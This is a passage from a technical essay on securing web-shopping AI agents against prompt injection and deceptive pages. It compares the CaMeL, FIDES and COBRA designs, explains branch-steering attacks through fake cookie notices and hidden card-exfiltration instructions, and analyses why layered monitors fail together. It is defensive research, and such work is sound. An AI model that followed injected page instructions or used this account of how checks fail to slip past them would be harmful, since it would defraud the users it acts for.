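CaMeL fixes the whole plan in advance, while FIDES lets the planner decide one step at a time. The FIDES planner can also read a hidden value, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, so the first rule blocks any payment it tries to make.

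Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. Against a basic agent without checks, 152 attacks succeeded, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. But FIDES also completed fewer tasks. When nobody attacked, it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 41.0% of the travel tasks, compared with 98.8% and 70.0% for the basic agent. Many of the banking tasks it failed required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

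### The shoe purchase as a program

A plan for buying the running shoe could look like this, where `read` calls the quarantined model:

```
pages = search_shops(shoe, size)
offer = read(pages, "cheapest offer: shop and price")
if offer.price <= 120:
    pay(to=offer.shop, amount=offer.price, deliver_to=home_address)
else:
    tell_user("no offer within the limit")
```

| Value | Where it comes from | Integrity | Confidentiality |
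|---|---|---|---|
| `shoe`, `size` and the limit of 120 | The user's request | Trusted | Public |
| `pages` | Websites | Untrusted | Public |
| `offer.shop` and `offer.price` | The quarantined model's reading of `pages` | Untrusted | Public |
| `home_address` | The user's profile | Trusted | Secret |

The program handles page A well. The hidden instruction to send the card details elsewhere reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools, and the program has no step that sends card details to a third party. At most, the instruction can cause a wrong shop or price in `offer`.

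However, a strict integrity rule also blocks the purchase from an honest shop. The price, which decides whether the program reaches the `pay` line, and the payee's name both come from web pages, so both are labeled U whether the shop is genuine or fake. The confidentiality rule also blocks the purchase, because no one has authorized this shop to receive the user's address.

The agent can buy from a shop that the user didn't name only if someone loosens the policy. A policy that accepts any payee for payments of up to $120 would allow orders from both the genuine shop and page B's fake outlet.

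### Why web pages are harder

In AgentDojo, the agent acts through named tools with clear meanings, such as one that sends an email with a given recipient and text. A browsing agent mostly clicks and types. The same click can open a tab or confirm a purchase, depending on what the page shows at that spot, so the click itself gives a policy little to check. The planner also can't see the page, so it doesn't know whether a cookie notice will appear, where the size menu is, or whether the shop will ask for a login.

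Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting. Their version, CaMeL-NOVA, has the planner write a program with branches for everything that might happen before it has seen the screen. Each step follows the same pattern:

1. A quarantined vision model describes the current screen.
2. A second quarantined call compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and answers yes or no.
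3. The interpreter takes the branch that the planner wrote for that answer.

The plans become long. A CaMeL plan for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and about 4 branches, while a NOVA plan averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches. Roughly half of the plan goes unused on any given run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation. With isolation, it solved 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) within five. They also report a gain of up to 19% for UI-TARS, a small open model, counting three attempts. On the first attempt, however, UI-TARS solved 51 of 339 tasks with isolation and 60 without it.

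The figures for a single attempt are the better guide to shopping, because a benchmark can reset the computer after a failed attempt, but a shop won't cancel a wrong order just because the agent's next one is right. Most of the difference between setups came from the planner. Three very different vision models scored within 3.3 percentage points of each other with the same planning method, so the loss may shrink as planners improve.

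### Control flow, data flow and branch steering

CaMeL-NOVA guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that an agent executes only actions in a plan made from trusted input, so text on a page cannot add a step. But pages still supply the answers that select a branch of the plan, and an attacker can try to influence those answers.

Branch steering means misleading an agent into a harmful path that its approved plan already contains. The fake cookie notice from the discussion of pages A to C is an example. Nearly every plan for a web task includes a branch for accepting cookie notices. If an advertisement looks like one, the vision model misidentifies it as a cookie notice, the interpreter takes the planned branch, and the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on another site.

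Foerster and colleagues found that such attacks worked, even against checks that compared two readings of the same page. They expect attacks to be easiest against routines that appear in almost every plan and hardest against specific ones such as transferring money, where the attacker would have to mislead several steps in a coordinated way. Writing routines for the web's usual obstacles into the planner's instructions made blind planning workable, but it also makes the plan easier for an attacker to guess.

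To stop branch steering, an agent also needs data-flow integrity, the guarantee that untrusted content cannot determine which planned branch the agent takes or set an action's critical values. Taken literally, this guarantee is too strict for shopping, where the user wants the agent's decision to buy to depend on the price on the page. A practical system has to let untrusted values influence the plan while limiting the consequences.

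### COBRA's constraints on each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, called COBRA. Before the agent opens any page, the planner writes a branching program from the user's request and attaches constraints to each branch on the sites the agent may contact, the operations it may perform and the values it may send. During the task, a small vision model reads the screen, and ordinary code checks what it reports against the constraints.

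Code also checks what leaves the computer. Because the effect of a click can't be known from the click alone, COBRA inspects the web request it produces. It also inspects calls to tools that websites offer directly to agents through a standard called MCP. If the constraints allow a payment of $89, COBRA blocks a request with $140 in the price field. When the agent leaves a branch, the permissions for that branch expire.

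COBRA can check a site in more detail if the user has approved an agent sitemap, which lists the site's operations and their fields. Without one, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts.

The researchers tested COBRA on 101 tasks of their own, from bank transfers to warehouse logistics, and it blocked all 199 attack cases. On the 74 cases that ordinary agents can also run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against a plain dual-LLM agent. When the researchers switched off the COBRA component that each group of attacks targeted, 87.6% of the attacks succeeded, so the protection comes from the constraints.

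The standard agent ran on UI-TARS, a model with 7 billion parameters, and a frontier model would probably resist more of the attacks. The attacker knew how COBRA works but couldn't see the plan. An attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke a constraint that applied at that moment. COBRA is designed to block such actions, so the 0% result shows that the planner wrote suitable constraints for these tasks and that the code enforced them, but it doesn't cover harm from actions the constraints allowed.

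COBRA also kept 97% of "benign utility", with four false alarms in 138 harmless runs. The 97% compares it with the plain dual-LLM agent, which had already paid the cost of planning blind. A broader test with 361 computer tasks and up to five attempts for each compares COBRA with unrestricted agents:

| Models | Tasks solved without COBRA | Tasks solved with COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS alone, then with GPT-5 as planner | 85 (23.5%) | 133 (36.8%) |
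| Claude Sonnet 5 | 184 (51.0%) | 140 (38.8%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 152 (42.1%) | 92 (25.5%) |

A weak agent gains more from a strong planner than it loses to the restrictions. A strong agent loses about a quarter of the tasks it could do without them, and Kimi K2.5 lost more than a third.

On four benchmarks by other researchers, COBRA blocked all 1,259 attacks that fell within its threat model. Another 53 attacks fell outside it, but separating planning from reading still stopped 30. The remaining 23 resemble page B more closely than anything COBRA blocks. In 13 of them, the agent made exactly the call the user wanted, but a dishonest server did something else. In two others, the harm came from the meaning of a text the agent had permission to post.

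On one of these benchmarks, COBRA's protection also depended heavily on sitemaps. Of 19 attacks that tried to trigger a forbidden request, 14 stayed on a site the agent was allowed to use. COBRA blocked all 14 when it had a sitemap and none when it didn't. Few websites publish this kind of sitemap. A tool that drafts them automatically covered every operation needed in 18 of 25 website tasks, but someone still has to review the draft.

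A sitemap could help with page C. If it lists the membership as a field of the checkout request, the constraints can forbid the membership even if the page has ticked it. But COBRA can't constrain a field that the sitemap leaves out, and the shop that profits from the membership would normally write the sitemap.

The check can also fail for prices. Some shops send only item numbers at checkout, so COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where it may confuse the shop's price with a number in an advertisement or a review. Zingrillo and colleagues say that COBRA cannot enforce a firm limit on the total in that case. A card issuer can enforce one because it receives the amount.

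### Where a value came from and whether it is true

If the user asks COBRA for the shoe at the lowest price from any shop, COBRA can't reach the fake outlet's own site, because a page can't add itself to the permitted sites. It can't reach any other shop the user didn't name either. But if the user permits one large marketplace, the fraudster can open a store there and list the shoe at $89 from an "official outlet". The constraints permit the site, the purchase and any price up to $120, so the order goes through.

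Finer labels would not prevent this. Compare two listings with the same words, price and address, one from a seller the brand has authorized and the other from a seller it has not:

1. The agent receives the same text from the same place in both cases.
2. Labels depend only on where values came from and how the program combined them, so both listings get the same labels.
3. The policy decides from the values and their labels, so it makes the same decision about both.

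Any such policy pays both sellers or neither. To tell them apart, it needs a fact from somewhere else.

A trusted label also doesn't guarantee that a value is true or that a decision based on it is sound. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Amounts and dates had trusted labels, while the transactions' descriptions were untrusted and hidden. The model judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without looking at the description, and no rule prevented this. The labels were also assumptions, since Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. On a live site, whoever assigns the labels has to guess who can write to each field.

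The exception for short answers shows most clearly that tracking where data comes from doesn't establish whether it is true. Willison lets a category through to the privileged model, and Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted page steer an action with consequences. This is a reasonable risk with injected instructions, because one bit is too little to carry a command, but one bit is enough to convey a false claim. If the plan asks whether the shop is an official outlet, and the quarantined model reads page B and wrongly answers yes, that answer can be enough to make the agent pay the shop $89.

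*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) sets a more ambitious standard, under which an agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. This rules out complying with Page A's demand for card details, which has nothing to do with choosing a shoe. But the seller's identity is relevant to the task, so an agent can meet the standard and still believe a false claim about who the seller is and pay the fake outlet.

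The published tests mostly leave this case out. COBRA's scoring does not count harm that stays within the constraints, and Costa and colleagues discounted attacks that altered text the agent passed on but did not change its steps. Both choices suit a study of injected instructions, but they mean that neither 0% result shows how a shopper would fare with page B.

### Taking critical facts only from approved sources

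The first way to extend the guarantee is to take the critical fact from a source the seller can't write to. Suppose the brand publishes a list of authorized retailers, and the user has approved that list. Two lines of the program change:

```
retailers = fetch_approved("the brand's list of retailers")
offer = read(pages, "cheapest offer", allowed_shops=retailers)
```

Even if the quarantined model is wrong, the program now lets it choose only among the shops on the list. A dishonest page can still influence that choice, but the worst it can do is send the order to a more expensive authorized retailer, at a price of up to $120, which is a small enough harm to accept.

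COBRA already has a rule of this kind. It accepts a critical value from the user's request or an authorized source, but rejects the same value if only an untrusted page supplies it. In the 33 cases that test this rule, turning it off raised the attack success rate from 0% to 55%.

This moves the trust to whoever runs the source and whoever approved it. A fraudster who copies the brand's website can also copy its list of retailers and add a name, so someone must know the address of the real list beforehand. The user can also introduce the error. COBRA treats the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes in a fake shop's address that they got from a chatbot, the shop has a trusted label before the plan exists.

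The approach also takes upkeep. COBRA stores a fingerprint of each approved site description and asks for fresh approval when anything in it changes. A list of retailers protected the same way would need new approval whenever the brand added or dropped a shop. As *SPA* notes, rules about the origin of particular values are more expressive than simple labels, but the guarantee then depends on each rule being written correctly. Some things that matter also have no approved source. A brand's list can settle who may sell the shoe, but not whether the reviews are honest or whether the shoe suits the user's feet.

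### Requiring independent sources to agree

Where no approved source exists, the agent could require several sources to confirm a claim before accepting it. CaMeL, FIDES and COBRA have no such rule, and their labels can't provide one because combining two untrusted values always gives another untrusted value (U ⊔ U = U), even when the values agree. A designer would have to add a rule that raises a claim's trust label when enough sources match.

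Suppose a claim is false and each of three sources has a 10% chance of repeating it. If the sources are independent, the chance that all three repeat it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If a fraudster runs all three, they always agree, so checking three sources protects no better than checking one.

Labels can provide part of the check. In one version of FIDES, the integrity label is the set of people who could have written a value. A rule could then require that no one could have written more than one of the confirming sources. But the sets identify people by account or domain, and one fraudster can own many of both. At Barth and colleagues' price of about $5 per site, four extra, seemingly independent sites would have cost about $20, less than a quarter of what page B takes from one customer.

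The rule therefore shifts trust to whoever judges that the sources are independent. It works best with sources that are slow or expensive to fake, such as a long-established retailer directory, but these are already close to being approved sources. It also requires extra page visits on every purchase and, like a merchant allowlist, penalizes honest new shops.

### Asking the user

All these systems can ask the user as a fallback, and when they ask matters. If a critical value is missing from the request and no authorized source can supply it, COBRA's planner asks for it while writing the plan, before the agent opens any page. Nothing on a page can trigger a question later. At that point, no dishonest page has influenced the user, at least through the agent. But in the shoe example, the missing value is the shop, so the user has to do the search they wanted to delegate.

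CaMeL and FIDES can ask the user later, when there is an offer to look at. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with two kinds of question. The user can approve a single action, or endorse a piece of untrusted content, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains ten small jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, the extended system needed 19.2 interventions for the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of the tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES. No people took part, and the researchers counted the approvals that a person would have had to give.

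Endorsement is a good tradeoff when the danger is a hidden command, because a person who reads the email will probably notice it. When the danger is a false claim, endorsement is worse than approving actions one by one. A user who endorses page B marks everything on it as trusted, including the "official outlet" claim, and every later step may rely on that claim without further approval.

Labels can still reduce the number of approval requests, since the agent needs to ask only when an action depends on untrusted data. In a test with simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, the extended system needed no approvals, but the tasks were posting a comment or upvoting a post, which didn't require the agent to read what others had written.

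Labels can also improve the question put to the user. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers may manipulate what a prompt shows, and suggest that prompts display the origin of the data, which a page can't alter. For page B, the prompt could state that the words "official outlet" come only from the shop requesting payment. The system can establish this reliably because it concerns only the data's origin. The user would still have to check whether the claim is true, but would know that nobody else has vouched for it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work.

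## When several defenses are deceived by the same page

None of the protections described so far reliably stops the $89 sale on page B, so a developer might combine several of them. Security engineers call this defense in depth. An attack that gets past one layer should meet another, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. Each layer misses some deceptive pages.
2. If any layer can block the action, a page succeeds only when every layer misses it.
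3. So the page's chance of success is the product of the layers' miss rates.

Two layers that each miss 10% of deceptive pages will together miss 1% only if they fail independently, meaning that when one layer misses a page, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it too. Layers that read the same page often don't fail independently.

### The joint failure rate

Suppose the planner misses a deceptive page with probability p₁, and a separate detector misses it with probability p₂. The correlation ρ measures how closely their misses go together. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the planner and the detector always miss the same pages. The probability that both miss a page is

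p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the answer under independence. The rest is the covariance, the amount by which joint misses exceed that product. When both miss 10% of pages, the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Pages that both miss | Pages the detector misses, out of those the planner missed | Average attempts until one page gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
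| 0 | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | About 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10 |

The third column measures the detector's value, because the detector makes a difference only on pages that the planner has missed. The last column assumes that attempts are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, an adaptive attacker needs about a fifth as many attempts as the developer would calculate by multiplying the rates.

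### Programs written separately that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get reliable programs the same way. Several teams would write the same program, and a computer would run all the versions and use the majority answer. The method assumes that separate teams make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

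In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran a million more on it and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

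Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such tests if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

One Virginia program failed on 323 tests. One of the Irvine programs failed on all of those and on 613 others, so it would have caught none of the Virginia program's mistakes. The correlation between their failures is still only about 0.59, because of the Irvine program's 613 additional failures. A developer who wants to know what a detector adds should therefore measure how often it misses the pages that the planner missed, and not rely on the correlation alone.

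The students had instructions not to discuss the project, and the shared mistakes involved programs from both universities. Some came from the same gap in understanding. For example, more than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson warned that their result, from a single application, might not extend to others. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misstating their work.

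A mathematical model from the same period explains why such failures coincide even when nobody copies. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review the model, which Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written independently then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

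P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] and Var(θ) are the mean and variance of the failure rate across inputs. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, and the programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates predicts.

The same reasoning applies to web pages. Suppose 80% of fake shops are crude, and the planner and the detector each catch all of them. The other 20% are polished, and each layer has an independent 50% chance of missing one. Each layer then misses 10% of all fake shops, and 5% get past both, which is five times the 1% expected from multiplying the two miss rates. If the fraudsters stop making crude shops, each layer misses 50% and 25% get past both.

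Detectors of injected instructions do vary this much. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the pattern-matching part of his detection tool on three collections of attacks he had not used to build it. It caught about 92% of commands that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones.

Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance between the two patterns:

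P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the covariance between their difficulties is negative, and programs built with the two methods fail together less often than independent programs would. For a browsing agent, adding another model is therefore less useful than adding a check that tends to fail on different pages.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

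Many proposed layers are language models, and they may make the same errors even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

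Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Upgrading both the planner and the detector should therefore reduce how many mistakes each makes, but make the remaining ones more alike.

ρ measures whether models fail on the same cases, which isn't quite the same as whether they give the same wrong answer. Kohli (2026) measured ρ directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by a majority of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair on average. When all nine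 agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes, which for n models is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine models, this gives about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most annotators isn't always clearly wrong. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much annotators disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on these pairs.

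*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar correlation in e-commerce data labeling, a task closer to shopping. Among 21 judges, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If those values held for a planner and a detector that each miss 10% of deceptive pages, 5.8% of deceptive pages would get past both when they came from the same family, and 4.1% when they came from different ones. Using a second supplier would therefore help, but the combined miss rate would still be about four times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

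Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes are similar to their own. A checker built on the planner's own model may therefore be too ready to approve what the planner proposes.

These studies used exam questions, sentence pairs and product labels that were not designed to deceive. Their correlations may not carry over to fake shops, whose authors choose claims that readers tend to believe.

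### Which layers see something other than the page

On page B, the planner reads "official outlet" and decides to buy. A detector that looks for injected instructions reads the same page and finds none, because the page contains none. The planner then tells the user that it has found the shoe at an official outlet for $89. The planner, the detector and the user's check of that message all rely on evidence the fraudster wrote, so they are not three independent layers of defense, though a developer might count them that way.

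| Layer | Evidence it uses | Who determines that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The page | The fraudster |
| Detector that reads the page | The page | The fraudster |
| Summary shown to the user | The planner's conclusion | The fraudster, through the planner |
| Chrome's critic | The user's goal and metadata about the action | The user and the planner |
| Domain-age check | The date when someone registered the address | The domain registry |
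| Payment network's record | The merchant's account and history of disputes | Banks and earlier customers |

Chrome's critic never reads the page, but it also receives nothing that would differ between a genuine shop and a fake one.

A domain-age check uses evidence from outside the page. If code refuses to pay shops whose address is less than 90 days old, a fraudster who copies a brand's site to a new address the week before Black Friday fails the check, whatever the page claims. The fraudster can get around the check by registering the address in the summer or buying an old one, but both take planning or money, while writing "official outlet" on a page takes neither. The check also rejects every honest shop whose address is less than 90 days old.

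A payment network could check its records for earlier disputes with the merchant. A fraudster can choose the business's registered name but can't delete customers' past complaints. These records don't protect the first buyers, though, because there are no disputes until those buyers notice that no shoes came and contest the charge.

The two checks may still fail together. A patient fraudster who buys an old domain may also take over an established merchant account, and then both the address and the payment record look respectable. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, some fraudsters are harder than others for every method to catch. But a single sentence on a page can no longer defeat both checks, because a fraudster has to do separate work to defeat each one.

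### CaMeL-NOVA's two redundancy checks

Another way to add a layer is to give a model a different view of the same page. An old experiment with the interceptor programs suggests this could sometimes help. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Ammann and Knight took inputs on which a version had failed, changed them slightly and ran the version again. It failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault, so small changes to the input avoided some failures but not others.

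Foerster and colleagues tested two checks of this kind on CaMeL-NOVA, the design that writes its whole plan before reading the screen. Both checks were supposed to stop fake cookie notices from steering the agent into a harmful branch of the plan. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the vision model's proposed click location with the page's underlying code. In the other, GPT-5 examined the screenshot and the vision model's answer. If a check detected an attack, the agent stopped.

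| | Comparison with the page's code | Second model examining the screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Fake cookie notices flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms on 17 harmless tasks | 4 | 3 |
| False alarms on the 8 browser tasks among them | 3 | 3 |

The false alarms accumulated across up to five attempts per task. Nearly all happened because a check mistook a genuine cookie notice for a fake one.

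Each check faced a different version of the attack, and the second model faced the more advanced one, so we can't tell from the detection rates which check is better or how often both would miss the same fake notice. Ten runs per check is also a small sample. Foerster and colleagues attribute some of the failed attacks to plans that happened to handle cookie notices differently, so it isn't clear that the checks stopped all 6 and 5. A separate attack on the vision model itself got past both checks, even though the researchers had tuned them to accept many false alarms.

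Comparing the screenshot with the page's code exposed a fake cookie notice when the advertising network had written the code around the advertisement, because the network's own label identified it as an advertisement. The comparison failed when the advertiser could supply the code, because the screenshot and the code then both showed what the attacker had written, and they agreed. The code was useful evidence only where someone other than the attacker controlled part of it.

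The checks also raised the model costs for 17 tasks with five attempts each, from $5.40 without checks to $11.57 with the comparison against the code and $18.37 with the consensus check.

### What the user sees at the approval step

Most designs rely on the user as the last layer of defense. A person's background and experience differ from a language model's, but a person can correct the agent's mistake only if they know or see something the agent didn't take into account.

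An approval request that repeats the agent's own account doesn't provide this. It would repeat page B's false claim and probably omit page C's membership. In both cases the user's mistake follows from the agent's, and ρ is close to 1 no matter how carefully the user reads it.

The user sometimes has new information. A wallet may name the seller from its own records instead of the agent's description, and the user may remember the brand's real address or notice that the total is higher than expected. If they open the page themselves, they see the same evidence as the agent but may notice different parts of it.

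Looking at the page is a weak safeguard against page C. In the SusBench experiments, both people and agents missed pre-ticked options more than half the time. If a person checking the agent's cart were as attentive as those participants and missed things independently of the agent, both would miss the membership in about a third to a half of cases.

Asking for approval too often makes users miss more errors, whereas a request written by the deceived agent makes the user's errors more correlated with the agent's. OpenAI and Meta both warn that people approve requests without reading them, and people who have approved many correct purchases have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Suppose the agent is deceived on 10% of risky purchases. A tired user who approves three in four requests without reading them, but sees independent evidence in the fourth and always understands it,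 reduces the losses to 7.5% of risky purchases. An alert user who reads every request but sees only the agent's summary leaves them at 10%. Fewer requests would help the tired user, but the alert user would need better evidence.

The size of either effect for browsing agents is uncertain. Participants in SusBench and DECEPTICON did the shopping themselves instead of approving an agent's choices, and Kolluri and colleagues tested approval requests without human participants. Foerster and colleagues note that a user could approve CaMeL-NOVA's plan before it runs. No page has influenced the user or the agent at that point, but the plan is long and can't name a shop that the agent hasn't found yet.

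### When to count a layer as separate

The examples suggest a test. Suppose the planner has already believed the page. A second layer counts as separate for that deception if it receives some fact that

- would be different if the page were honest, and
- comes from someone other than the page's author.

If no such fact reaches the layer, it has no basis for distinguishing the deceptive page from an honest one, so the developer shouldn't multiply the layer's miss rate by the planner's.

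Whether a defense counts as separate depends on the deception. Chrome's critic counts as separate on page A, because sending card details to another site doesn't fit the user's goal, but not on page B. On page C, the user counts as a separate defense if the approval request shows a total from the payment system, but not if it shows only the agent's description of the cart. DECEPTICON's guardrail model, which read the same pages as the agent, doesn't count as separate, and agents with that guardrail still fell for about half of the dark patterns.

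The evidence suggests that partly correlated layers still help, so one could object that the test is too strict. At a correlation of 0.5, adding the detector cuts the share of deceptive pages that succeed from 10% to 5.5%. Knight and Leveson also calculated how their programs would perform in groups of three that decided by majority vote. According to Littlewood and colleagues, these groups were on average ten times as reliable as the single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs. *SynthAVE* reports that its panel of 21 judges did better than any one judge, even though their errors overlapped enough to leave only 2.6 effective votes.

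Layers that read the same text have also helped against injected instructions, as they did when Deep and colleagues combined their defenses. In one of Munirathinam's tests, an attack designed to evade one detector cut that detector's detection rate from 100% to 0%, but the full set of detectors still caught all 20 attacks. Without the trained classifier, the set caught 14. Munirathinam was testing his own tool, and an attacker who targeted all the detectors instead of one might do better.

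So a developer shouldn't discard a layer just because it fails the test. The test determines how much protection the developer may claim for the layer, and multiplying the miss rates of correlated layers overstates that protection. Whether the layer is worth having depends on how many of the planner's misses it catches and on the resources it uses.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model because weaker models can outvote it. Kohli's panel scored 77.7% on a second set of sentence pairs, where its best member scored 84.2%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But if any layer of a browsing agent can block a purchase alone, an extra layer can't increase the number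 of deceptive pages that get through. On the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time.

Letting any single layer block a page can increase false alarms. Four layers that each wrongly block 5% of honest shops will together block about 19% if their errors are independent, but only 5% if they all block the same shops. Layers that are better at catching each other's misses may therefore also block more honest shops. CaMeL-NOVA's checks raised false alarms on three in eight browser tasks.

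It is still hard to measure how much protection the layers give together. For moderate miss rates, a developer can collect pages that deceived the planner and count how many also get past the other layer. This becomes impractical for very low rates. If the planner and the detector each miss one page in a thousand, independence implies that both miss one in a million, and confirming that would take about three million test pages without a single joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly argued that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates required when lives depend on them. They didn't think the subjective arguments for independence were strong enough to replace an experiment.

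## How to divide the work between the model and the limits

Developers and users have to decide how much to rely on a model's judgment and how much on limits, without knowing exactly how often either will fail. OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's cyber security agency and a group of large banks have all published views on this. None of them expects deception to stop, and they differ mainly over whether to work first on the model or on the system around it.

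### OpenAI and Anthropic

In its December 2025 post about Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its answer was mostly to improve the model faster than attackers can improve their attacks. OpenAI's attacking model has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the defending agent's reasoning and test attacks in a simulator. OpenAI wants users to be able to trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". It called deterministic guarantees, which hold every time, "challenging" for this kind of attack. It also left some limits to users, advising them to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when the task allows.

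In March 2026, OpenAI put more weight on limits. It compared an agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards but deals all day with strangers, some of whom lie or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but still expects some customers to mislead the worker, so the company's software limits how much the worker can refund to each customer. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human in the same position would have and build those.

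At the end of the same post, OpenAI says it expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering, the manipulation of people into harmful actions, better than a human would. It adds that this isn't always feasible or cost-effective. A better model would make fewer mistakes, and the refund limit would still cap the cost of each one. But OpenAI offers no experiment to support its expectation, and developers can't buy a maximally intelligent model today.

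OpenAI has since added a harder limit, Lockdown Mode, meant for the small number of users who might need it (Bonifacic, June 2026, *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection*). It restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables live browsing and Agent Mode, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Security researchers found a way around it, which OpenAI has patched. Code that enforces a limit can have flaws too, but a developer can usually fix a specific flaw once someone finds it.

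When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it set the more ambitious goal of building agents that handle high-value tasks without significant injection risk. It tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with the improved safeguards, which include classifiers that scan all untrusted content. Anthropic still called a rate of about 1% a "meaningful risk".

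Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had a rate of 13.8% without safeguards and 1.9% with them. The safeguards therefore reduced the rate more than the change of model did. However, Anthropic's three stated priorities (training, classifiers and expert testing) are all meant to improve recognition of attacks, and none of them limits what a successful attack can do.

### The case for starting with limits

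David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post on the agency's blog. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges for the outsider's benefit. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fully repair a language model because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

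He therefore advises developers to put safeguards in ordinary code around the model's actions, and to treat marking or filtering untrusted text as a way to make attacks harder. He also suggests logging failed tool calls, since an attacker may cause repeated failures while refining an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". Researchers at Google DeepMind likewise concluded that hardening the model isn't enough by itself.

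Some outside experts objected to OpenAI's December post on similar grounds. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who said that red teaming catches obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". He doubted that the tradeoff would make sense for everyday users until agents had clearer boundaries on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow.

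### Is being deceived a human weakness or a technical flaw?

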